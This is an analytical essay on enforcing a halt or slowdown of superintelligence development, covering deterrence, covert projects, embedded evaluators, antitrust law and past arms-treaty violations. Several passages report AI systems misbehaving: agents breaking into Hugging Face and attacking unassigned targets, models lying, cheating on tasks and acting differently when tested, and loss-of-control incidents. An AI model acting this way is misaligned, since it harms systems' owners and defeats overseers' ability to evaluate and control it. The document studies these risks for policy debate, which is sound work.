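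An analysis that MIRI published in December 2025 is more worrying for supporters of a halt. It suggests that "catch-up" progress might cut the computing needed to match a capability somebody else has already reached by as much as 60-fold a year. At that rate, the computing needed would fall a hundredfold in just over a year, compared with about four years at the threefold annual rate assumed in the draft treaty. This should help a hidden project reach the last public frontier, but going further could be much slower, because nobody would have shown what works. A ban on research should also slow catch-up progress itself, though nobody knows by how much.

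### Threats of sanctions and force

Fear of punishment is the part of the plan aimed most directly at governments. Much of the debate about it concerns Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Delaney writes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that the three expect great powers to stop a rival's race to ASI with cyberattacks on its data centres, or even physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

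In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, a drafter of the treaty, tests that proposal against the usual conditions for deterrence. States need a red line that they can explain and monitor, and that anyone building ASI must cross. They must be able and willing to respond when someone crosses it. The harm they threaten must outweigh what the other side hopes to gain, and the other side's leaders must take that harm into account.

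Abecassis finds that MAIM does badly on several of these conditions. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line, but that comes very late and would be hard to see from outside. Sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it. Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, in which players act out a race between the United States and China, neither cyberattacks nor physical strikes have halted AI development.

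He would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where monitoring is more practical, and the draft treaty does this. The treaty also makes delay more useful than it would be in a race. If sabotage sets a covert project back by two years, lawful researchers have two more years to work on safety. In an open race, much of that gain would go to the saboteur's own AI programme.

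However, a threat of delay may not frighten a government that expects ASI to let it dominate the world. Other states could threaten greater harm, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, but that would carry a greater risk of war. In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that national security officials will understand the danger well enough to act. They say that even a state's allies will fear a loss of control if it lets AI systems design their own successors with minimal oversight.

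### The comparison with today's race

The treaty's drafters have a much lower opinion of the open AI industry than critics who seem to assume, when comparing it with hidden projects, that it takes reasonable care. Scher and colleagues expect that, on the present course, a private company would probably build ASI with minimal public oversight, and that ten people or fewer might control it. Companies that hope to use AI to solve alignment have not published detailed plans for doing so. Their current models still lie to users and cheat on tasks, despite the developers' efforts to stop them.

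Some secrecy also exists without a ban. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* suggests that underground AI organisations are already at work but have little chance of beating the leaders. It also mentions a partly secret company, which the public knows about only because its founder announced it and which has disclosed little since.

The industry's recent record supports the drafters' low opinion of it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* says this ended much of the optimism among researchers, though its writer became more wary of a pause while studying the idea. The aftermath is better evidence for the critics, because the sponsor of a covert project would have tried to prevent the disclosure and outside investigation that followed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack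 within days, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August.

The prospect of a ban could make the race worse. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* warns that companies might hurry to finish before the law changed. A commenter replies that a rush is less dangerous now than later, because today's systems are weaker and less money is at stake. Companies might also behave more responsibly to persuade legislators that a ban was unnecessary. His best guess is that these calming effects would outweigh the rush, but he admits that the balance is unclear.

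### Countries outside the treaty

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, lists underground development and uncooperative countries among the dangers of pausing in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*. The group thinks that economic sanctions may be enough to make countries comply, but that military force might be necessary in extreme cases.

In November 2025, MIRI examined the problem of countries that don't join a treaty and accepted the critics' point that partial membership favours reckless developers. These countries could also do harm without building ASI themselves. Member states might secretly move research there, and companies based there could undercut rivals that have to pay for inspections. Those rivals would then lobby their own governments against joining.

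MIRI relies mainly on the draft treaty's export controls. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out and become obsolete, and better algorithms might take many years to make up for the shortage. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, makes a similar case in Persuasion (2026), but warns that monitoring could become impossible within a few years.

MIRI's proposal would also make membership attractive. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and rich countries would help poor ones pay for monitoring. Member states would ban the sale of AI services from countries outside the treaty. These incentives should work well on a small country that wants cheap computing and access to foreign markets, but less well on a government that sees ASI as the key to its survival.

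A country outside the treaty would be most dangerous if it already had many chips and believed it could finish before anybody stopped it. MIRI admits that other countries might then abandon the treaty and join the race, if they had their own chips and doubted that sabotage would work. MIRI therefore considers it vital that every country with very large numbers of advanced chips join the coalition.

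### Researchers who leave and criminals who recruit them

Because so few people can advance the frontier, MIRI worries that even a handful of emigrants could greatly strengthen a foreign project. The draft treaty would require members to forbid their people and companies to fund, host, teach, supervise or equip banned research anywhere. A researcher who moved to a country outside the treaty could face arrest for continuing the work.

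MIRI also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research. This would help people who lost their careers to the treaty and force a rogue state to offer more to attract them. But money would do little to stop someone who opposes the ban on principle from leaving. Members could discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to rogue states, as the United States already does with some scientific staff. Stricter travel controls, however, would give authoritarian governments an excuse to confine scientists.

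A critic of the draft asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building ASI, since cartels are rich, hard to defeat and interested in unusual technology. The critic expected a ban to leave many useless chips for cartels to buy and many angry researchers for them to hire. A supporter of the treaty conceded the problem was not trivial, but replied that owners could still make money from their chips by running existing models under inspection. Governments would also pursue smugglers and recruiters, much as they do in counterterrorism. Few people know how to do frontier work, and most of them would be under strong social pressure to refuse.

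A cartel would also have little commercial reason to try. It would have to spend heavily for years on research it could not openly sell, and doing so would draw the attention of every major intelligence service. A criminal group seems more likely to sell chips to a covert state project than to build ASI. Such sales would still defeat part of the treaty, because the state would get hardware without leaving a trail through its own companies.

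### A supervised shadow project

After ten years without frontier research, governments might know too little about what a hidden project could do to tell whether a suspicious building full of chips was a minor violation or an emergency. One proposed remedy is a "shadow" project, in which international authorities would try to reproduce what a covert project might have achieved. They would supervise the work closely and use only as many chips as they believed a covert project could have.

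The supporter of the halt who set out this idea has mixed feelings about it. Sometimes he thinks it would create a real danger in response to an imaginary threat. At other times he compares it to companies hiring people to attack their computers to find weaknesses. He argues that if international supervision could make ASI research safe, countries could allow supervised research in general instead of halting it. He thinks supervised work would be safer than the present race but would still carry a substantial risk of losing control. He leaves the question to negotiators.

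A shadow project's results would also depend on the authorities' guess about the number of hidden chips, and a guess that was ten times too low could falsely reassure them. If the project succeeded, it would create new methods and models that spies could steal, giving a covert team the outside discoveries that isolation should have denied it. The authorities could reduce this danger by stopping the project well short of the old frontier, but they would then learn less about a covert team that had gone beyond it.

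### If leaders only partly believe in the danger

Much of the optimism about enforcement assumes that world leaders think ASI would probably kill everyone, including themselves. Most leaders who believed this would have no wish to cheat and would go to great lengths to stop anyone who tried. Another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, admits that less frightened leaders might act differently. If a government saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, it might be reckless enough to try building ASI. The supplement considers such odds badly mistaken and expects a coalition of frightened great powers to deter any leader who believed them.

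The more likely a government thinks extinction is, the smaller the threat needed to deter it from building ASI. Suppose it values a safe victory in the race at 1 and extinction at −5. If it puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent, finishing the project is worth 0.95 − 5 × 0.05, or 0.70. If other countries have an even chance of stopping the project first, they must threaten a loss greater than 0.70 to deter it, which is an enormous penalty if the prize is world dominance. If the government puts the chance of extinction at 15 per cent, finishing is worth only 0.10, and a far smaller threat is enough. Above about 17 per cent, it would not want to build ASI even without a threat.

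On these assumptions, moderate concern about AI does much to deter cheating, even if leaders don't share MIRI's near-certainty of doom. But the example leaves out fear of a rival, which would make a government accept a greater risk. Doubt about the danger also makes the threat of military enforcement less credible to a nuclear power, since leaders who put the danger at 5 per cent will be reluctant to bomb its data centres.

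Partial belief in the danger of ASI could be worse than none. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* argues that a government might understand how powerful ASI would be before it understood how hard ASI would be to control. Officials would then see China as the threat, and the obvious response would be to build ASI first. The essay compares this with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of nuclear energy, which failed even though governments recognised the danger of nuclear weapons. The same partial belief could lead a government to sign a treaty because it feared its rival's project, while secretly continuing its own.

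Leaders might support a halt for other reasons. Scher and colleagues think it would also help with mass unemployment, the misuse of AI and dangerous shifts in military power. But voters who feared for their jobs might be satisfied with limits on the sale and use of AI, and *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* doubts that a coalition of such voters would object as strongly to AI development. A treaty based on their worries could close commercial laboratories and leave military ones open.

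MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) imagines a world where either the United States or China is fairly sure that ASI would kill everyone, the other is worried enough to hesitate, and some other states and companies are openly hostile to a halt. MIRI concludes that deterrence would fail against the most determined of these opponents, so the coalition would have to defeat their projects, by force if necessary. Two superpowers might manage that against a company or a small country. They could hardly do it to each other, so if the hesitant superpower changed its mind, the other would have to tolerate its project, race it, or risk a nuclear war.

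## The case for keeping frontier research legal and inspected

A third group would keep frontier research legal but slow it or attach conditions to it. They share the critics' worry that banned work would continue in secret, and they agree with supporters of a halt that today's race leaves too little time for safety. They want the leading developers to keep working at known sites, where inspectors, outside evaluators and perhaps rival governments can see their work.

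### From the employees' letter to Amodei's plan

The idea has many supporters inside the AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Researchers at the think tank IFP later put the number of signatories above 1,300 and identified three claims in the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, automating it would be seriously risky, and building the option to slow it down is a good response.

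The employees asked only for the option to slow down, but on 12 September Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should actually do so. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. In the July attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had also attacked targets nobody had given them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

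He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the alignment of that year's models would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn far more from them. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Slowing down without stopping would also avoid one of Belrose's objections to a pause, since researchers would keep getting stronger models to test their methods on.

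Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps to assess the alignment of models during training as well as afterwards. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
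2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei would meanwhile go on restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

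Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding alone would make frontier AI harder to see, because the most capable models would stay inside the companies for longer.

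*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who endorsed variations of the proposal. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not endorse it. According to *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, from the French technology site Clubic, he argued that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models because customers won't buy a dangerous product.

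*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace frontier development more generally. The essay still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. Anthropic's six-week training delay is a small, voluntary version of the policy it proposes.

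### What outside evaluators can see so far

In October, Anthropic began to carry out its pledge by giving a team from METR employee-like access, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and certain details of model design.

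In a separate review, METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's researchers had seen benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed Anthropic's staff. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, admitted that the company "redacted a lot", partly because explaining the speed-up would help others go faster. The redactions make METR's work harder to check, but the public still learned how fast a leading company was moving without learning its methods. Nobody could expect a covert project to publish such a figure.

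OpenAI has so far offered less than Altman promised. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from them for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and that it chooses which employees they may speak to.

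Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if other employees approach Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

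The rule about conversations weakens the case for inspected research, because worried employees are among the people most likely to expose what a company is hiding. But Apollo obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so outsiders should learn about at least some of the gaps. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements as voluntary steps by OpenAI but says they do not meet Altman's commitment.

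### Why a licensed developer might hide less

A developer who wants to continue under a ban has to hide everything, whereas a licensed developer can raise money, hire staff and sell products openly for as long as the licence lasts, and has to hide only what breaks its conditions.

Suppose a company values unrestricted research at 100 if nobody finds out, and inspectors catch half of all violators, who then suffer a loss worth 50. Under a ban, secret research is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50, or 25 on average. Obeying is worth nothing, so the company cheats. If a licence allows lawful work worth 70, and violators lose all of it, cheating is still worth only 25, so the company obeys. But if the conditions are so strict that lawful work is worth only 20, the company does better to cheat. The advantage of a licence over a ban therefore shrinks as governments slow the work down further.

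A licence also lets governments impose safety duties. They could require a developer to admit evaluators, report incidents and limit its use of AI to build successor systems, and could withdraw the licence if the developer refused. Amodei argued in an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that governments should have authority to intervene in the deployment of systems that present significant risks, according to Outlook India. Courts can also reach a company that operates legally. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

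Legal research might also make any remaining hidden project less dangerous. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. A halt would leave defenders with older systems. But continued legal research also gives spies new models and methods to steal, which is one reason Amodei wants stronger protection against theft.

Nobody can revoke a superpower's licence the way a government can revoke a company's. The 2025 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes addressing this by controlling chips. Each government would regulate its own developers, for example by requiring approval before the largest training runs. An international agency would certify these national rules, and only countries with certified rules could import advanced chips. This follows the NPT's bargain, and the leading countries could also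 offer safety knowledge.

A bargain that offers chips in exchange for inspections works only if countries that comply can buy the chips. Amodei would keep restricting China's supply while seeking its cooperation on safety, because he fears a slowdown might otherwise let China overtake the United States. His position is understandable, but the restrictions would remove the most valuable reward Washington could offer Beijing for accepting inspectors.

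### Whether supervised research would be safe enough

Supporters of a halt object that inspectors might simply watch a company lose control of its AI. The break-even figures used earlier show how much inspection would have to reduce the risk. Suppose a halt leaves a 10 per cent chance that a hidden project succeeds. If that project carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe and an orderly restart carries 5 per cent, the total risk under the halt is 7.5 per cent. Suppose also that legal, inspected research halves the chance of a successful hidden project. The legal work must then carry a risk below about 6.3 per cent to do better than the halt. If the present race carries a 10 per cent risk, inspection and pacing would have to remove more than a third of it.

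Nobody knows whether AI companies could build frontier systems safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes that Anthropic can do so, or why he expects to notice in time if it can't. Amodei answers that the danger depends on how carefully people build and test the systems, and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible. He would make that judgement under heavy commercial pressure, so it would be safer to give the decision to somebody else.

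There are also far too few evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He says that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. After the Hugging Face attack, outside investigators spent six days on site at OpenAI and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

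AI models can make inspection harder by behaving differently when they recognise a test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, describes this problem in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Embedded evaluators can partly address it by studying training and everyday use inside the company as well as formal tests of a finished model. Apollo's work at OpenAI covers all three.

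Even good evidence may change little if evaluators have no power to act on it. METR could tell the public that Anthropic had doubled its speed, but Anthropic remained free to go faster. Legal penalties would help, although Mowshowitz thinks a determined company could probably game any rules legislators wrote for risk reports. He says Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's AI law, SB 53, and another that it treats as the real one.

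### Cheating, competition and antitrust law

Treaty sceptics doubt that a speed limit would hold any better than a ban. A company that used more AI in its research than the rules allowed would not need a secret facility, because it could do so on declared chips alongside its lawful work. An inspector who only counted chips would miss the violation, though an evaluator inside the company might notice it. The United States and China would therefore have to give each other's inspectors deep access to their laboratories or trust reports from organisations that the other side had chosen.

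A voluntary limit also faces pressure from investors. Anthropic and OpenAI filed confidentially over the summer to go public at valuations of $1 trillion or more, according to Clubic. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and investors to one that doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem and quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter and thinks survival depends on coordination.

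In the United States, however, coordination between AI companies might break the law. The Sherman Act restricts agreements between rivals to reduce output, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that opponents could characterise a joint slowdown as such an agreement. Existing law only partly protects joint research. Nine days after Amodei published his essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development.

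Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, suspects the leading companies want regulation and an exemption to keep newcomers out. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the request a pretext for a cartel.

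Other antitrust specialists think much of the cooperation is already lawful. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says companies need no exemption for legitimate work on safety and security, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A 2014 government statement already reassures companies that want to share technical information about cyberattacks, but it does not settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop AI. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies could have proposed joint safety protocols and let slower releases follow from them.

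A joint safety standard could do harm if companies agreed not to exceed it. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing, after working together on cleaner engines, to do no better than the law required. A legal limit on the speed of AI development would avoid most of these problems, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its rivals. Amodei's proposal for legislation is therefore less vulnerable to legal challenge than a voluntary pact, although it must overcome opposition from a president who opposes such controls.

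### Four questions that divide the three positions

Critics of restriction, supporters of a halt and supporters of inspected research disagree partly about values, such as how much a delay in curing diseases matters. They also disagree about four questions of fact:

1. How often do parties to an agreement cheat, and how often do they get what they wanted? Supporters of inspected research also need a legal route to make cheating less common.
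2. Is hidden work much more dangerous than open work, as critics of a treaty need it to be?
3. Can a state or private group hide enough chips, electricity and skilled people to build dangerous AI? The answer matters as much for a speed limit as for a halt.
4. What does restriction do to safety research, and how much can researchers learn without stronger models?

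## What hidden weapons programmes achieved under past treaties

Governments have secretly broken arms treaties before. The Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons programme, which it expanded just as it was agreeing to a convention that banned such weapons. Iraq spent much of the 1980s trying to enrich uranium for a bomb while it belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Critics of an AI treaty can cite both cases as proof that banned work goes on, although the Soviet Union faced no inspectors and Iraq never got its bomb.

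### The Soviet Union and the Biological Weapons Convention

The Soviet biological weapons programme began in 1928, when it was legal. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* points out that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of such weapons, so a state could still develop and store them. By the late 1960s the programme had stagnated. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) cites one of the programme's scientists, who claimed that the military command had considered closing it.

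The United States gave up its biological weapons in November 1969. Britain proposed a treaty that would have banned research as well as weapons and included on-site inspections. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions. Governments signed the convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

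Soviet leaders had already decided to cheat. At the end of 1971 the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the biological weapons programme, which would use genetic engineering to create germs that could defeat vaccines and antibiotics. The motives of the people who pushed for it had little to do with the treaty. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, feared that Soviet biology would fall hopelessly behind the West's, and he knew the party would pay for weapons. He supposedly remarked that nobody in the Central Committee would finance ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military side, wanted to defend his struggling programme.

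The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons. American officials had helped to spread that story. After November 1969, and until mid-1971, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret offensive programme continued. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in which they say the deception may have led to a great expansion of work on anthrax. Leitenberg's later testimony to Congress concludes that it did not influence the Soviet decision to violate the convention. Both could be true, since without the deception the programme might still have gone ahead, but with less work on anthrax. Openness did little to correct the impression. When the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained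 that the visit was superficial.

The Soviet Union ran by far the largest and most sophisticated biological weapons programme of any country, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. It occupied 40 to 50 facilities and a test island in the Aral Sea. Many of the facilities belonged to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian organisation. Its managers had a cover story that the research was civilian, and a second one, for people who knew a little more, that it was for defence against enemy germs. Only 30 of the 4,200 staff at one institute were cleared to know that the work was offensive. The Biological Weapons Convention made these stories easier to tell because it allowed research and defensive work on the same germs. An AI treaty that permits medical and other narrow systems would give cheats some of the same cover.

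Leitenberg writes that by 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them. It also had seven or eight reserve plants that together could have started producing thousands of tons within a year of an order. The weapons it held were less advanced than its research. The stockpile still consisted of older strains without genetic modification, and the aircraft meant to deliver them could not reach any part of the continental United States except Alaska.

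Western governments suspected a breach, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but had no proof until October 1989, when the director of one of the institutes defected to Britain. By then the Soviet Union had been violating the treaty for more than 14 years. The programme continued even after it was exposed. American and British leaders and officials raised the matter privately as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied everything, although Politburo papers show that he knew. Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992 and promised to dismiss the officials responsible, but left them in their posts. Talks on visits to the military laboratories collapsed in 1996, and three of them were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

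One episode suggests that inspectors would have made a difference. In November 1986 the Politburo began to discuss destroying the stockpiles, because a chemical weapons treaty being negotiated seemed likely to bring foreign visitors to Soviet sites. But they planned to destroy only the weapons and keep the rest of the programme, and the army delayed even that until late 1989. The prospect of inspection led Soviet leaders to start hiding the evidence rather than comply.

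The convention probably did not cause the expansion, since the decision to expand came first and was made mainly for domestic reasons. It may have made cheating more attractive, because the Soviet Union could expect an advantage over rivals that complied. This resembles the "change of the winner" that critics fear, although the United States had already ended its programme for its own reasons. The case shows most clearly that a great power can sign a ban that has no inspections and still run a huge illegal programme for many years.

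### Iraq before the Osirak raid

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, which gave the IAEA the right to inspect the nuclear material Iraq declared. In the mid-1970s Iraq tried to buy a French reactor of a type that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused and sold it a research reactor instead, at a site known as Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, said publicly in 1975 that the purchase was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

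Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that Iraq's Osirak reactor would have been a poor place to produce plutonium for a bomb. The CIA thought the reactor could yield about 1 kilogram of plutonium a year. Iraqi scientists estimated 2 kilograms, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms. To divert enough for one weapon, the Iraqis would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked at the site continuously and filed daily reports, and France could have responded to any diversion by cutting off the fuel.

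Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, was among those who thought the inspections would fail. Iraq could invent a reason to keep inspectors out, as it did for a few months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid. But some French technicians stayed even then, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

Scholars disagree about whether Iraq had a weapons programme before 1981. Reiter reports that Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a bomb in defiance of the NPT. That claim comes from the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom other insiders accuse of exaggerating his role. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who has worked with newer Iraqi sources, finds that Iraq had no covert weapons programme before that year. She thinks the reactor was meant to give Iraqi scientists the know-how they would need if Iraq ever acquired a larger reactor without inspectors.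 Her study, quoted in a USC Dornsife article, describes Iraq's earlier pursuit of a weapons capability as "both directionless and disorganized". Her account seems more reliable, though even on her account Saddam wanted to keep the option of a bomb.

### What the Israeli raid changed

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli jets destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in less than two minutes, before it had started up. Israel was not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no treaty body had found Iraq in breach or authorised an attack.

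Within months of Osirak's destruction, Saddam released Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison and told him to build a bomb in secret. Jafar persuaded him to stay in the NPT, arguing that leaving would reveal Iraq's intentions: "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Inspectors could then continue to confirm that Osirak was in ruins. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse their facilities, disguise them and mask the heat they gave off. Reiter says that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures are somewhat uncertain because much of the detailed evidence about the programme comes from Hamza.

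Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes that the raid set off a covert programme but forced it onto a slower technical route, uranium enrichment. For years the scientists made almost no progress. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, describes repeated meetings in which they blamed one another for delays. In 1985 they promised Saddam a breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be, and by 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline. Progress came only after Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, took over. He ignored Saddam's rule against seeking help abroad and bought equipment from Germany and other countries.

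When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected enough enriched uranium for a first bomb in 1993 or 1994. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had stayed out of Kuwait. In a 2011 article she placed Iraq on the threshold of a nuclear capability in 1991, but in a 2016 article she wrote that Kamil was wrong to tell Saddam the same thing in late 1990. Evidently, "threshold" in the 2011 article could describe a programme still some years from a bomb.

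Iraq hid its nuclear weapons programme for about ten years. Inspections of its declared sites did not reveal the programme, which came to light after Iraq lost the 1991 war. According to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, the UN inspectors who then entered the country were surprised by how extensive the programme was.

Jeremy Tamsett defends the raid on Osirak, arguing that Iraq's lack of a bomb in 1991 is itself proof of success. Without the raid, he says, Iraq could have spent its enrichment money on secret reactors to make plutonium. Reiter replies that Iraq began planning a secret reactor only because it had lost Osirak. He adds that Iraqi scientists had not yet solved the problems of designing a weapon, so they would have had no bomb by 1991 with either uranium or plutonium. No one can know what would have happened without the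 raid, but it seems to have done more harm than good. It destroyed a reactor that France and the IAEA were monitoring, and ten years later Iraq was much closer to a bomb than it had been in 1981, through work at sites that neither monitored.

Iraq hid its nuclear weapons programme because another country bombed the Osirak reactor, even though Iraq had accepted inspection of it. Governments that see this happen learn that declaring a facility tells enemies where it is. The draft AI treaty would gather chips into declared data centres, and governments will be more willing to declare them if members use force only against concealed sites.

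*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer from International Security, suggests that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A state with hardly any nuclear industry may decide that rebuilding costs too much. One that already knows how to make bomb material can rebuild quickly and has more reason to try. She calls this no more than a plausible hypothesis because in 2011 she could find only three comparable attacks, one of which was wartime sabotage in occupied Norway.

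### Germany, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran

| State and rule | Inspection | What it hid | How outsiders learned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Treaty of Versailles | Allied officers until 1927 | Training with aircraft, tanks and poison gas in the Soviet Union | Press reports and a Reichstag speech in 1926 | Trained men and designs for open rearmament in the 1930s |
| North Korea, NPT from 1985 | IAEA from 1992 | Plutonium, later uranium enrichment | IAEA samples in 1992, US intelligence in 2002 | Left the treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 |
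| Libya, NPT from 1975 | IAEA, declared sites | Centrifuge work and imported parts | Intelligence on its suppliers | No bomb, gave up in late 2003 |
| Syria, NPT from 1969 | IAEA, declared sites | A suspected reactor | Israeli intelligence | Israel bombed it in 2007 |
| Iran, NPT from 1970 | IAEA, declared sites | Enrichment plant, weapons research until 2003 | Exiled opposition group in 2002 | No bomb by the June 2025 strikes |

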